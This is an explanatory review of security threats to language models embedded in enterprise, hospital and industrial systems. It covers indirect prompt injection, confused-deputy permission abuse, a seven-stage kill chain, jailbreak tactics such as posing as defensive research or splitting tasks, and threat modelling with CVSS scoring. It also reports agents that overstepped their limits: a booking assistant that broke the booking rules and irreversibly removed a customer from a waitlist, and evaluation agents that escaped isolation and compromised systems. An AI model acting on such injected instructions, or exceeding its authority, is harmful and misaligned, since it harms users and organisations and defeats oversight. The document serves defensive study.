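# How language models embedded in enterprise, healthcare and infrastructure systems can be used to attack connected systems

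## How language models are connected to business, hospital and industrial systems

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Most people know them from chatbots. Organisations now also build these models into their own software, where the model's output determines which record the software opens, which message it sends and which job it starts. A model used this way is an embedded model. In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) treat the model as one part of a larger system. The other parts may include a user interface, databases, modules that process inputs and outputs, and APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another.

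How much harm a bad output can do depends on what the model is connected to. A plain chatbot can give a wrong answer. Some systems add retrieval, in which software fetches documents or records and places them in the model's input, so anyone who can write to those documents can influence the answer. A bad output can do more harm in an agent, an embedded model that can take several steps towards a task and call tools, such as a function that reads a record, sends an email or runs code. According to Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, a summary of a 2026 report by the network company Cisco, many enterprises have connected assistants to their ticketing systems, code repositories, chat platforms and cloud dashboards. Some of these assistants query internal databases or start workflows with little human involvement.

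An attacker who can influence what such an agent reads may therefore influence what the connected systems do, without logging in to any of them. The extent of that influence depends largely on how the agent is connected to them.

### One request, from question to action

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) describes a hospital assistant that answers patients and clinicians. Its design is ordinary enough to serve as an example of how such a system handles a request. Suppose a doctor asks it to summarize a patient's medication in Polish, to go with a discharge letter.

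A web application checks who the doctor is and passes the question to the orchestrator, the software that plans the steps, hands context to the model and calls the tools. In this design the orchestrator has a planner that picks a workflow and prepared prompt text, an executor that makes the calls, and a data pipeline that holds intermediate results. The executor fetches the patient's record from the hospital's records platform. The orchestrator then joins the model's standing instructions, the doctor's question, the record and a description of each available tool into one long text, which becomes the model's input.

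Instead of an answer, the model may return a request, in a fixed format, to call the translation tool. The model executes nothing itself, so the orchestrator parses the request and makes the call through a connector, which is the link to another system together with its stored credentials. The orchestrator then adds the tool's reply to the same long text and runs the model again on all of it. This time the model may produce the summary or another request, for instance to file the letter in the patient's record. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the orchestrator reaches a limit.

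Much of the text in that loop comes from people other than the doctor. The record holds notes from other clinics and perhaps messages from the patient, and an outside company supplies the translation. Yet the calls often run on the connector's authority, no matter who wrote the text that prompted them. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew eight security boundaries through this assistant and treated every flow across them as a possible way in. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with the agency's American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, also lists memory as part of an agent. Text that an agent keeps in memory can still affect what it does days later.

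### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

SQL injection is an older example of a similar problem. An attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form, and a carelessly written site passes it to the database, which runs it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the site sends the command and the visitor's text separately and the database never treats the text as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, cites a comparable safeguard in processors called the no-execute bit, a hardware flag that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor will not run it.

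A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model does not distinguish between the two and only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word). His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model receives that line along with the recruiter's instruction and may act on it.

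This is prompt injection, in which text, an image or audio makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker is a user who types the instruction. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker plants the instruction in a web page, email or document that the application later retrieves. The CV is an indirect case. Most of the relevant routes into hospitals and companies are also indirect, because an outsider seldom has an account on the assistant but can nearly always send it something to read.

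In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that people confuse it with jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse. A company that confuses the two may conclude that it has no problem because its assistant never discusses explosives. But the assistant could still follow an injected instruction to forward an email, since it would not ordinarily refuse to forward one.

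Developers wrap each stretch of input in a label for its role (system, user, tool output and so on) and train the model to give tool output less authority than the user's words. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built a classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates which role the model assigns to each token. They trained it on identical web passages wrapped in different labels, so that it could learn only the effect of the labels. When they applied it to injected text, it returned the role that the text imitated, not the role on its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The method needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it to directly check commercial models that they reach only through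 an interface. The paper does offer a mechanism for what practitioners had known mainly from experience, that the style of a passage can influence a model more than its source does.

Sources differ on how likely it is that this can be fixed inside the model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that turn instructions and data into vectors in one shared space, unless the architecture enforces a separation. The result rules out a guarantee for such models, but it doesn't set a minimum rate at which attacks succeed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures from the record so far that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. David C thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection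 was. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) is more hopeful and lists designs that researchers could pursue, including input regions with enforced types and an external policy engine that decides which content may authorise an action. But it considers today's delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful practice, not a hard security boundary.

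### The confused deputy

The damage a planted instruction can do depends on the model's permissions. Security engineers use the term confused deputy for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an organisation gives an agent write access across its file system so that it can install software patches. An employee outside the IT department asks the agent to apply a patch and also clear the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee has no right to delete them.

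In another of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool attached to a procurement agent and uses the agent's broad access to alter contracts and approve payments. In the audit log, these look like routine actions by a trusted agent, which delays detection. The agencies wrote both scenarios as hypothetical examples, which show how the pattern works but not how often it occurs.

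Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because this check would depend on a distinction that the model fails to make. He recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and another developer: when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If a stranger may not query the customer database, a model reading the stranger's email should not be able to query it either. The rule is appealingly simple, but it would stop agents from looking up restricted data while handling strangers' emails, which is what many companies bought them to do.

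### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent retrieve private data and send it out. Moving data out of an organisation without authorisation is called exfiltration.

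The channel for sending data out is the easiest to overlook. Email tools are an obvious example, but Willison points out that any web request can also send data out, including a request to load an image, as can a link that a user clicks. Vendors have usually fixed reported flaws of this type by closing that channel rather than by preventing the injection. A company that connects tools from several suppliers can reopen the channel without noticing, because each tool may look harmless alone.

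Having all three makes data theft possible but not certain, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The test does not cover other harms. An attacker can falsify a patient's allergy list or cancel a delivery without getting data out, as long as the model reads untrusted content and has permission to write.

### From one system to the next

Lateral movement is the spread of an attack from the first compromised point to other agents, users, applications or machines. In an ordinary network, attackers tend to spread by using stolen credentials or software flaws. An intruder on one laptop might find a saved password or access key and log in elsewhere as its owner, or exploit an unpatched flaw in an internal service to take over the machine that runs it. Defenders respond by patching software, giving each account only the access it needs, and segmenting the network so that machines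 in one part cannot freely connect to machines in another.

Embedded models add routes that need neither a stolen password nor a flaw in the usual sense:

- Shared records. An agent writes an attacker's text into a ticket, calendar or patient note, and another agent or employee later reads it as the organisation's own.
- Messages. An agent with a mailbox or chat account sends the text on, under a name that colleagues trust.
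- Delegated permissions. An agent acts in another system with rights that a user or administrator lent it for some other purpose.
- Chained agents. One agent's output becomes another's input. Help Net Security gives the example of a compromised research agent that slips hidden instructions into a report, which a financial agent then reads and acts on by making trades nobody intended.

Attackers can also combine conventional intrusion with an agent's access to other systems. A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate shows how this can happen through security failings that were familiar before language models existed. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing the component's privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises the component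 by conventional means. The agent can call sensitive account functions because it still relies on the old permission decision. The agents are not isolated from each other, so the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

Much of this can take the form of automated abuse, which is misuse of an embedded model that runs, repeats or spreads without an attacker directing each step. Designers often give agents triggers, which are conditions under which they act unprompted. An agent that processes every incoming email will process a hostile one even when nobody is supervising it. The attack can then repeat with no extra effort from the attacker. Brodt and colleagues observe that a single poisoned document can affect every user whose application retrieves it. To spread, the attack also needs the agent's output to carry the instruction to a place where another agent will read it.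 Brodt and colleagues fit such sequences into a seven-stage kill chain, a model that divides an attack into stages so that defenders can see where to interrupt it.

### Manipulated agents, attackers' agents and wayward agents

Reports of "AI attacks" can mean at least three different things, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

An outsider who manipulates an organisation's own model uses the permissions that the organisation granted the model. The CV, the research agent and the hospital assistant are examples of this kind of attack, which is the main subject here.

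Attackers may instead use their own AI. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned in May that malicious actors embed models in their own workflows to automate reconnaissance and develop tools. Help Net Security mentions a China-linked group that reportedly automated 80 to 90% of an attack by jailbreaking a coding assistant and directing it at the group's targets. Such attacks can hit organizations that use no AI, so removing an embedded model from an organization's systems would not protect against them.

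Finally, an agent may exceed its authority with no attacker present. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a press report about an assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it could not reverse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites a far more serious case, in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without instructions from any outsider. For Hugging Face, this was an attack by somebody else's AI, so the same incident can fall into different categories depending on the point of view.

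The distinction matters more for interpreting evidence than for building controls. A measure of how much AI speeds up a skilled intruder does not show how easily a stranger could steer a hospital's own assistant. Limits on what the assistant may do work regardless of what caused a bad request, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes enforcing them at the action boundary, where a model's output becomes a file access, a command or a network connection.

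### Office networks and plant networks

In factories, power stations and waterworks, further boundaries separate a language model from the physical equipment. The computers and controllers that run physical processes are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to office IT. Engineers commonly picture OT and IT as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses this model to sort applications of AI. Level 0 contains sensors, pumps and valves. Level 1 contains programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read the sensors and drive the equipment. Level 2 contains the screens and supervisory systems that operators use to watch a process. Level 3 contains site-wide systems, including the historian, a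 database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, including email and purchasing. CISA typically places language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The AI at levels 0 to 3 is mostly of an older, predictive kind that spots anomalies or forecasts wear. CISA recommends that plants send data out to AI systems, so that those systems don't need standing access to OT, and that operators limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT.

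### An invented example: the maintenance assistant

A water utility might have an assistant on its office network. The assistant reads emails from contractors, drafts work orders in the maintenance system, and can query a copy of the plant's historian, updated hourly. It has no tool for sending email. A supervisor approves each work order before a technician acts on it.

Suppose someone posing as a contractor sends an email with a false instruction among the routine text. The instruction reaches the model without any break-in because the assistant is set up to read such emails. If the model follows it, the permissions on each connection determine how far the effects can spread to other systems.

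| System | Within reach? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft work orders | Yes | The assistant may write them |
| Copied plant data | Yes, to read | The query tool does not ask whose email prompted the query |
| An agent that orders spare parts from work orders | Possibly | Whether it acts on drafts or waits for approval |
| Technicians, and through them the pumps | Only through a person | The supervisor's approval |
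| Live historian, operator screens, PLCs | No | The assistant has no connector to them, and data flows only outwards |
| Payroll and customer records | No | The assistant's account has no rights there |

The last two rows are accurate only if the utility has configured those systems as described. If an administrator had given the assistant a general-purpose staff account to save time, payroll might well belong in the "yes" column.

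The assistant reads untrusted content and holds private data, and although it cannot send anything itself, a connected system could send the data out. Suppose the maintenance system automatically emails each approved order to the contractor who will do the work. Any plant readings copied into an order would then go to the contractor under the utility's own letterhead. A review of the assistant alone would miss this channel because it belongs to the maintenance system.

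The model's drafts can affect physical equipment only after the supervisor approves them. If a draft takes a healthy pump out of service for "inspection", she may catch it because she knows the pump was inspected last month, but she may miss it if it is her fortieth draft of the day. CISA warns that reliance on AI can reduce human oversight and situational awareness, so her approval is a real barrier, but its strength varies with workload and habit.

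Small design changes would alter the table. Adding only a reply tool would give the assistant all three of Willison's conditions. If "routine" orders were approved automatically, a stranger could put a job on a technician's schedule by email. Replacing the hourly copy with live queries would create a standing connection into the plant, and a tool that adjusted pump settings would make the PLCs reachable. David C's rule would instead limit the model's access. A contractor may ask for a job but may not browse plant data, so the model that reads the contractor's email should only be able to file a request.

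## General threat models: who attacks, from where, and in what stages

The attacker in the water utility example was a stranger with an email address. An intruder who controls an employee's account, or a company that supplies one of the assistant's tools, could attack the same assistant in other ways. Security engineers record these assumptions in a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can already reach and what they want. A system can be safe under one threat model and vulnerable under another, so a claim that an assistant resists attack means little without a stated threat model.

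### An outsider who plants content

An outsider has no account or network access and relies on indirect injection. Brodt and colleagues list 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, and about 30 of them begin with indirect injection. The entry points include web pages, emails, calendar invitations, support tickets, shared code and a web form for sales enquiries. In most of the others, the attacker types directly to the model.

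An outsider who plants an instruction on a web page often does not know which product will read it, what tools that product has or whether its model will comply. The attacker also cannot control when the attack happens, because it begins only when an application retrieves the page. However, an attempt takes very little effort and leaves no failed logins to notice.

### An intruder who uses the victim's own model

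Many intruders use administrative programs that are already on the machine, which security software tends to trust, instead of bringing malware with them. This practice is known as living off the land. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 6 in 10 detections as of 2023 pointed to such methods instead of traditional malware. The paper, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, considers what intruders could do if one of the trusted programs were a language model.

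The company HYAS Labs had already demonstrated malware that relies on a model. It had built a keylogger, a program that records keystrokes, and ChatGPT wrote the missing functions while the keylogger ran. Such a program has to contact a remote service, and defenders can block that traffic. If a model is installed on the victim's own computer, the malware can use it without that traffic.

Oesch and colleagues assume that the attacker has already taken over a user's profile. They wrote a script that finds a locally installed model without administrator rights and prompts it to write the harmful code. The initial file therefore contains descriptions of functions but not the code for them. The finished program covertly deleted files from a dataset used to train another model, and it restarted whenever the computer did.

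An intruder can't choose which model the victim has installed, so the paper sorts machines into four tiers. A machine with no local model is immune to this attack. A strongly aligned model, which is trained to refuse harmful requests reliably, requires a sophisticated jailbreak that may fail. A weakly aligned model requires only a simple jailbreak, and an "uncensored" model, whose makers have removed the refusals, requires none. In the researchers' test, a small version of Google's Gemma 3 refused an openly malicious request but complied when they presented it as defensive research. They also found that dividing a harmful job into small technical tasks helped to avoid refusals. This weakens the distinction between the tiers, since even a strongly aligned model would probably write a routine that starts a program when the computer boots.

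The demonstration used one script on one machine. The paper reports no success rate, no trial against security software and no lateral movement, and most of its argument concerns what attackers may do later. The model wrote code and had no connectors to other systems, so the intruder gained no access that the user's profile lacked. An agent with its own stored credentials might let an intruder reach systems that the stolen account cannot.

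### A compromised supplier

An attacker in the third position supplies a component, which may be a tool, a connector, a file of ready-made instructions or the model itself. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes this kind of attack in its top ten risks for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as compromised tools, prompts, plugins or other agents altering an agent's behaviour or exposing data.

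A malicious supplier has an advantage over the outsider because the orchestrator includes tool descriptions in the model's input. Text in a supplier's tool description therefore reaches the model on each request, without anyone having to open an email. Only two of the 36 cases in the table began with a malicious supplier, and neither attack spread. In April 2025, a malicious server posing as a tool provider stole the user's conversation history. In January 2026, a file that added a "skill" to Anthropic's Claude Cowork assistant led it to send out the user's files.

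Attackers can also use model files to exploit conventional software flaws, without a prompt. Oesch and colleagues cite work showing that common formats and software libraries let a model file run hidden commands when someone loads or uses it, and that the scanners built to catch this have limited coverage.

An attacker can also change position partway through an attack. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that text planted in a bug report could make a coding assistant insert a backdoor into a software project, in a form that passed human review. An attacker who began as an outsider would then have been in the position of a supplier to everyone who installed the software.

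### The seven stages

Kill chains, which divide an attack into stages, come from conventional security. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published a well-known one for network intrusions in 2011. Brodt and colleagues adapt the approach to what they call promptware, which is input that manipulates a running model to abuse an application's context, permissions and functions. Their chain covers attacks by outsiders and much of what an attacker in the supplier's position can do, but not flaws that can be exploited without a prompt.

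The first stage, initial access, ends once the attacker's instruction is in the model's input. The second is privilege escalation, which here means jailbreaking. The "privileges" are actions that the model could perform but would normally refuse because of its training or standing instructions, not user account permissions. The attacker can skip this stage if the request resembles normal work.

Reconnaissance is the third stage of the attack, whereas a conventional intruder does it before breaking in. The injected text makes the model report which files, tools and other agents it can access, and the next step of the attack can then depend on what the model reports. An attacker who has studied one product can plan these steps in advance.

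Persistence, the fourth stage, keeps the instruction available for later use. In the weaker form, the instruction sits in an email, document or calendar entry and takes effect only when the application retrieves that item. In the stronger form, it enters the assistant's long-term memory, which the application adds to every later conversation. Command and control, the fifth stage, lets the attacker change the instruction later. In an October 2024 demonstration, instructions stored in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly check a public web page for new commands.

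The sixth stage is lateral movement. The last, actions on objective, is the harm itself, such as stolen data, a fraudulent payment or a change to a physical device. If the agent can run code, the attacker may be able to install ordinary malware and begin a conventional intrusion from there.

In an article for Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues trace one case through the chain. Researchers put an instruction in the title of a Google Calendar invitation, and it entered the model's input when the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings. The researchers wrote the instruction to take effect later, which bypassed a safeguard on tool use. It remained in the calendar (persistence) and made the assistant open Zoom (lateral movement), which streamed video of the user without their knowledge (the objective). The attack involved no reconnaissance or remote control.

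The table below sets out what each stage requires, with a count of the cases that Brodt and colleagues credit with it.

| Stage | What it requires | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A way to get input to the model | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | Initial access; unnecessary if the model would do the task anyway | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | Initial access; optional | 1 |
| Persistence | A mailbox, document store or memory that the application reads again | 17 |
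| Command and control | Persistence, and an application that fetches content from the internet | 2 |
| Lateral movement | A link to another agent, application or user; persistence is optional | 11 |
| Actions on objective | Permissions that allow the harm | 36 |

Command and control depends on persistence because an attacker can't keep directing something that has disappeared. One of the two cases of command and control, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot, fits this rule only under a loose definition of persistence. The foothold lasted for a single session, while the paper defines persistence as surviving across sessions. The paper does not count several other attacks as command and control through prompts, because they achieved remote control by getting an agent to install ordinary malware.

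Lateral movement doesn't require persistence or command and control. Five of the 11 cases that show lateral movement have no persistence, since an instruction can pass from one agent to the next within a single task. None of the 11 has command and control, so the table contains no example of a self-spreading prompt that its author can redirect after release, although one is possible in principle.

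### Which boundary the attack crosses

Brodt and colleagues classify lateral movement by the boundary the attack crosses. Two forms stay on one device. In cross-agent movement, one agent corrupts the orchestrator's context, which triggers another agent in the same application. In cross-application movement, the assistant uses its operating system permissions to start a different program, as in the Zoom case.

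The other two forms of movement go beyond the device. Cross-client movement is between users of the same kind of application. For example, the Morris II experiment made email assistants copy the attacker's text into outgoing mail. The other form is between applications on different devices, through shared records or chained agents.

The paper's most striking claim is that these off-device forms let one injection compromise many systems instead of just one. This is possible, but how far an attack would actually spread depends on quantities that the paper doesn't estimate.

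Suppose that each compromised assistant sends the text to *k* new assistants, each of which follows and forwards it with probability *p*. One compromise then leads to *k* × *p* more on average. With ten recipients and a probability of 5%, the average is 0.5 and the outbreak soon dies out. At 20%, the average is 2 and new cases double each round until the attack runs short of new recipients. These numbers are invented, and real ones would vary with the model, the product and its users' habits. In Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues describe the spread of Morris II as "sublinear".

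The on-device forms don't multiply this way. An assistant that opens Zoom has reached another application, which increases the harm to one user but doesn't affect a second. One-to-many attacks also don't always involve lateral movement, since many assistants can read the same poisoned web page without passing anything on. Defenders would respond to a poisoned page by taking it down, but that wouldn't stop an instruction that assistants were already emailing to one another.

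### What the 36 cases show

Brodt and colleagues use their table to argue that attacks have grown from simple exploits into campaigns of several stages. The paper's abstract says that at least 21 of the 36 attacks cross four or more stages, but its introduction says at least 15. Counting the table's rows gives 22, of which 13 reach four stages, nine reach five and none reaches six. Fifteen is the correct count for 2025 and January 2026 alone, so the introduction may have used that subtotal by mistake.

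| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Any lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 11 |

The number of stages also depends on debatable coding decisions. An instruction that arrives by email is usually coded as having a persistence stage because the email stays in the mailbox, whether or not anyone showed the instruction working twice. The privilege escalation column is meant to record when an attack bypasses a safety or capability limit, but it includes entries such as automatic retrieval and automatic use of a tool. In those cases (EchoLeak, GeminiJack and an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot), the product arguably worked as designed. Without those three entries, the count of cases with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 19, which is still more than half.

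The lateral movement column, which covers 11 cases (31%), also needs careful reading. Four of the cases are permission abuse, in which an agent used rights it already had to reach something else. In one of these, an attacker induced a coding agent to expose a service to the internet, which is a serious failure but one that few people would picture as an attack spreading. In four others, the attacker's self-propagating text spread from one agent, user or code repository to the next. The remaining three moved through a software supply chain, a pipeline or a link between applications.

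The table is good evidence that a stage is possible, because one documented case is enough to show this. By January 2026, researchers had demonstrated persistence, remote control and spread between agents, much of it on widely used commercial products. None of the three cases from 2023 had any of these features.

The 36 cases are much weaker evidence about trends. The share with lateral movement rose from 25% in 2024 to 38% afterwards, but two more demonstrations of lateral movement in 2024 would have eliminated the rise. Brodt and colleagues chose cases they considered prominent, and that choice reflects who was publishing. The security researcher Johann Rehberger is the cited source for 12 of the cases. Ben Nassi, one of the paper's four authors, co-wrote three of the studies in the table, and all three are among the nine that reach five stages. Eight cases date from August 2025, perhaps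 because large security conferences take place that month.

The targets also changed. A chatbot that could only browse the web had few tools to misuse and no way to spread an infection. When vendors added memory, connectors and command-line access, researchers could demonstrate more stages of an attack. The longer chains may therefore reflect more capable products as much as more capable attackers. The change in products is reason enough for defenders to worry, but it doesn't show that criminals have made the same progress.

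The table has no column separating researchers' demonstrations from crimes, and most of the cases are demonstrations. The paper presents a November 2024 case as the first real financial loss. About $47,000 was extracted, on the 482nd attempt, from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI agent called Freysa. None of the 36 targets is a hospital or industrial control system.

A more systematic selection would remove some of these problems. Moia and colleagues searched four scholarly databases with a published query, found 2,217 references and narrowed them to their final list through stages that other researchers can check. But a literature search can't measure how often attackers succeed, because it counts what people publish.

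### What OWASP and MITRE add about spread

Two public catalogues also offer defenders a shared vocabulary. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, announced in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025), lists risks for people who build and buy agents. Two of its entries deal directly with spread.

The *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide*, a handbook from the vendor Palo Alto Networks, attributes insecure communication between agents to missing encryption, missing authentication or a failure to check what a message means. An attacker could then alter a message, replay an old one or change another agent's goal. Brodt and colleagues concentrate on agents that pass on text they have accepted. OWASP's entry on this risk adds messages that someone forges or intercepts in transit, which engineers can address with well-understood tools such as signatures. Signatures would not help if a genuine agent sent a poisoned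 message, because the signature would be valid.

The entry on cascading failures is broader, covering any fault that spreads through linked agents and grows as each one acts on it, even if no attacker caused it. A third entry, on identity and privilege, adds credentials as a route of attack. An agent may keep a colleague's login in temporary storage or inherit a role that nobody meant to give it, and it can then impersonate another agent.

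OWASP says the risks on its list are "not theoretical" and come from the experience of early adopters. In its announcement, it names an example of poisoned memory and one of rogue agents, but it describes the harm from forged messages and cascading failures without naming a case of either. OWASP may well have cases in mind, but the announcement is weak evidence that those two risks have led to real incidents.

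*ATLAS* (2026) is a much larger catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government. It groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals. The catalogue dates from 2020, but MITRE added command and control only in April 2024 and lateral movement only in October 2025. In ATLAS's description of lateral movement, an intruder moves from one part of an organisation's AI environment to another, for instance into model registries, training pipelines or the databases used for retrieval. Agents are valuable targets, according to ATLAS, because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. This gives an intruder with a foothold a reason to seek out an agent, which the demonstration by Oesch and colleagues lacked.

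MITRE also grades techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. A similar column would have made the table of 36 cases much easier to interpret. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by this grade and that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. A project with industry members, including the hospital operator HCA Healthcare and the engineering company Siemens, helped develop, update and expand the catalogue with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. That growth partly reflects cataloguing effort, so it does not measure how fast attacks are increasing.

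The three frameworks suit different jobs. The kill chain is probably the most useful for a team that wants to know where to interrupt an attack on its own assistant. OWASP's list works better as a checklist for reviewing a design with several agents, and ATLAS is more useful to people who investigate intrusions and need shared names for what they find.

### Is it malware?

Brodt and colleagues use the word "promptware" because they believe "prompt injection" suggests a single flaw that a good enough filter could remove, much as programmers dealt with SQL injection. They compare prompt injection with three older kinds of injection and find that it most resembles script injection, in which an attacker gets hostile code to run inside an application. Both can affect the whole application and lead to full control of a machine. The results also share names with familiar kinds of malware, such as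 spyware, information stealers and worms.

A sceptic could reply that these are ordinary cases of excessive permissions, which the confused deputy problem already explains. On this view, calling an injected prompt malware draws attention away from the people who granted the permissions, and may encourage companies to buy a scanner when they should be removing access.

The paper gives the sceptic a good deal of support. Its definition of promptware mentions the abuse of permissions, and it says that the capabilities of the compromised application limit the severity of an attack. It classifies four of its 11 cases of lateral movement as permission abuse. The paper also acknowledges a technical difference from most malware. A conventional program generally does the same thing each time it runs on the same system, while a model may follow an injected instruction once and ignore it the next time.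 Jailbreaks also become less effective as vendors update their models.

The paper answers this objection only indirectly, by pointing to behaviour over time. A description of an agent's permissions shows what an attacker could do in one step, but not that an instruction can stay in memory for weeks, fetch new orders or copy itself to other users. Defenders who think in stages can assume that some injections will get through and plan to stop the attack later, as Brodt and colleagues advise in Lawfare.

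Removing unnecessary permissions helps least against attacks that copy themselves. An email assistant has to read incoming mail and draft replies, and a worm that spreads between such assistants needs little more than that. Removing the assistant's other access would limit what the worm could steal, but it could still spread.

Such cases are a small part of the table, however. For an attack where one planted document leads one assistant to leak one user's files, "malware" adds little to the older explanation, and the Lawfare article's comparison with Stuxnet and NotPetya is exaggerated. Those were destructive campaigns against real victims, while most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers. The label is useful when an instruction persists or replicates, but in the other cases an organisation will learn more by asking who gave the agent its permissions and whether it needs them.

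## Threat models for hospitals, power grids and industrial control

None of the 36 cases in the kill-chain table involved a hospital or an industrial control system, so the table cannot show how a planted instruction could lead to a wrong dose or a damaged pump. Researchers have written separate threat models for hospitals and electricity grids, and government agencies have issued guidance for industrial plants. These documents describe in more detail what lies between a model's output and a patient or a machine.

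### The hospital assistant as a set of attack paths

Nagaraja and Bahsi built their threat model around the hospital assistant described earlier. Its orchestrator passes text between a web application, the records platform, the language model and outside resources such as translators and medical knowledge bases. They consider three possible goals for an attacker: leaking patient records, blocking staff access to records they need, and interfering with medical procedures by manipulating the assistant's advice.

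Each goal has its own attack-defence tree. The goal is the root, and the branches divide it into steps. The smallest steps, such as stealing an access key, are the leaves. Each control attaches to the step it makes harder.

Three connectors show how steps combine. The attacker must complete only one of the steps under an OR, but all of the steps under an AND, in any order. A sequential AND also requires a fixed order.

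Nagaraja and Bahsi divide every attack path into preconditions, an execution step and an impact. Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to change the assistant's medical advice. The precondition is control of a channel that carries text to the model, for example through a hijacked account or an infected computer. The execution step is delivering the malicious prompt, and the impact is unsafe advice. A sequential AND joins the precondition to the execution step because the attacker needs the channel before the prompt can reach the model.

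In the same tree's four other branches, an attacker could take over someone else's session with the model, manipulate the orchestrator's workflow, tamper with the model itself or intercept traffic between the user and the web application. An attacker who can write to the orchestrator's shared memory can corrupt whatever later steps read from it, without having to fool the model with a prompt.

The trees for the other two goals include less obvious failures. A badly designed cache might return an answer about one patient to another user. A translation service that stops responding could stall the assistant even when the hospital's own systems are working.

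### Scoring one path

To compare paths, Nagaraja and Bahsi use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Part of a CVSS score measures exploitability, or how easily an attacker can use the flaw:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | What it describes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | From 0.85 (over a network) to 0.20 (physical contact) |
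| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | 0.77 if low, 0.44 if high |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | 0.85 for none, 0.62 for an ordinary user's, 0.27 for an administrator's |
| UI, user interaction | Whether a legitimate user has to do something | 0.85 if not, 0.62 if so |

They match each leaf to one or more similar published software flaws and use their values. For an infected computer, they assume an attack over a network, with low complexity, no prior privileges and no action by the user. This gives a score of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The other four ways to control the prompt channel score lower: 2.84 for a hijacked account or a malicious insider, 2.22 for an intercepted web session and 2.07 for a stolen access key.

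An OR node takes the highest score beneath it, because an attacker will choose the easiest option. An AND node takes the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker. The precondition therefore scores 3.89.

Nagaraja and Bahsi adjust the execution step's complexity rating to match that of most of its preconditions, reasoning that a foothold that is hard to establish also makes the next step harder. Four of the five preconditions have low complexity, so the execution step also scores 3.89. The path's score is the lower of the two scores, which is again 3.89.

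They add the impact only once, at the root. Otherwise, a step that serves several goals, such as hijacking a session, would carry the harm of all of them. CVSS calculates impact from losses of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A):

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

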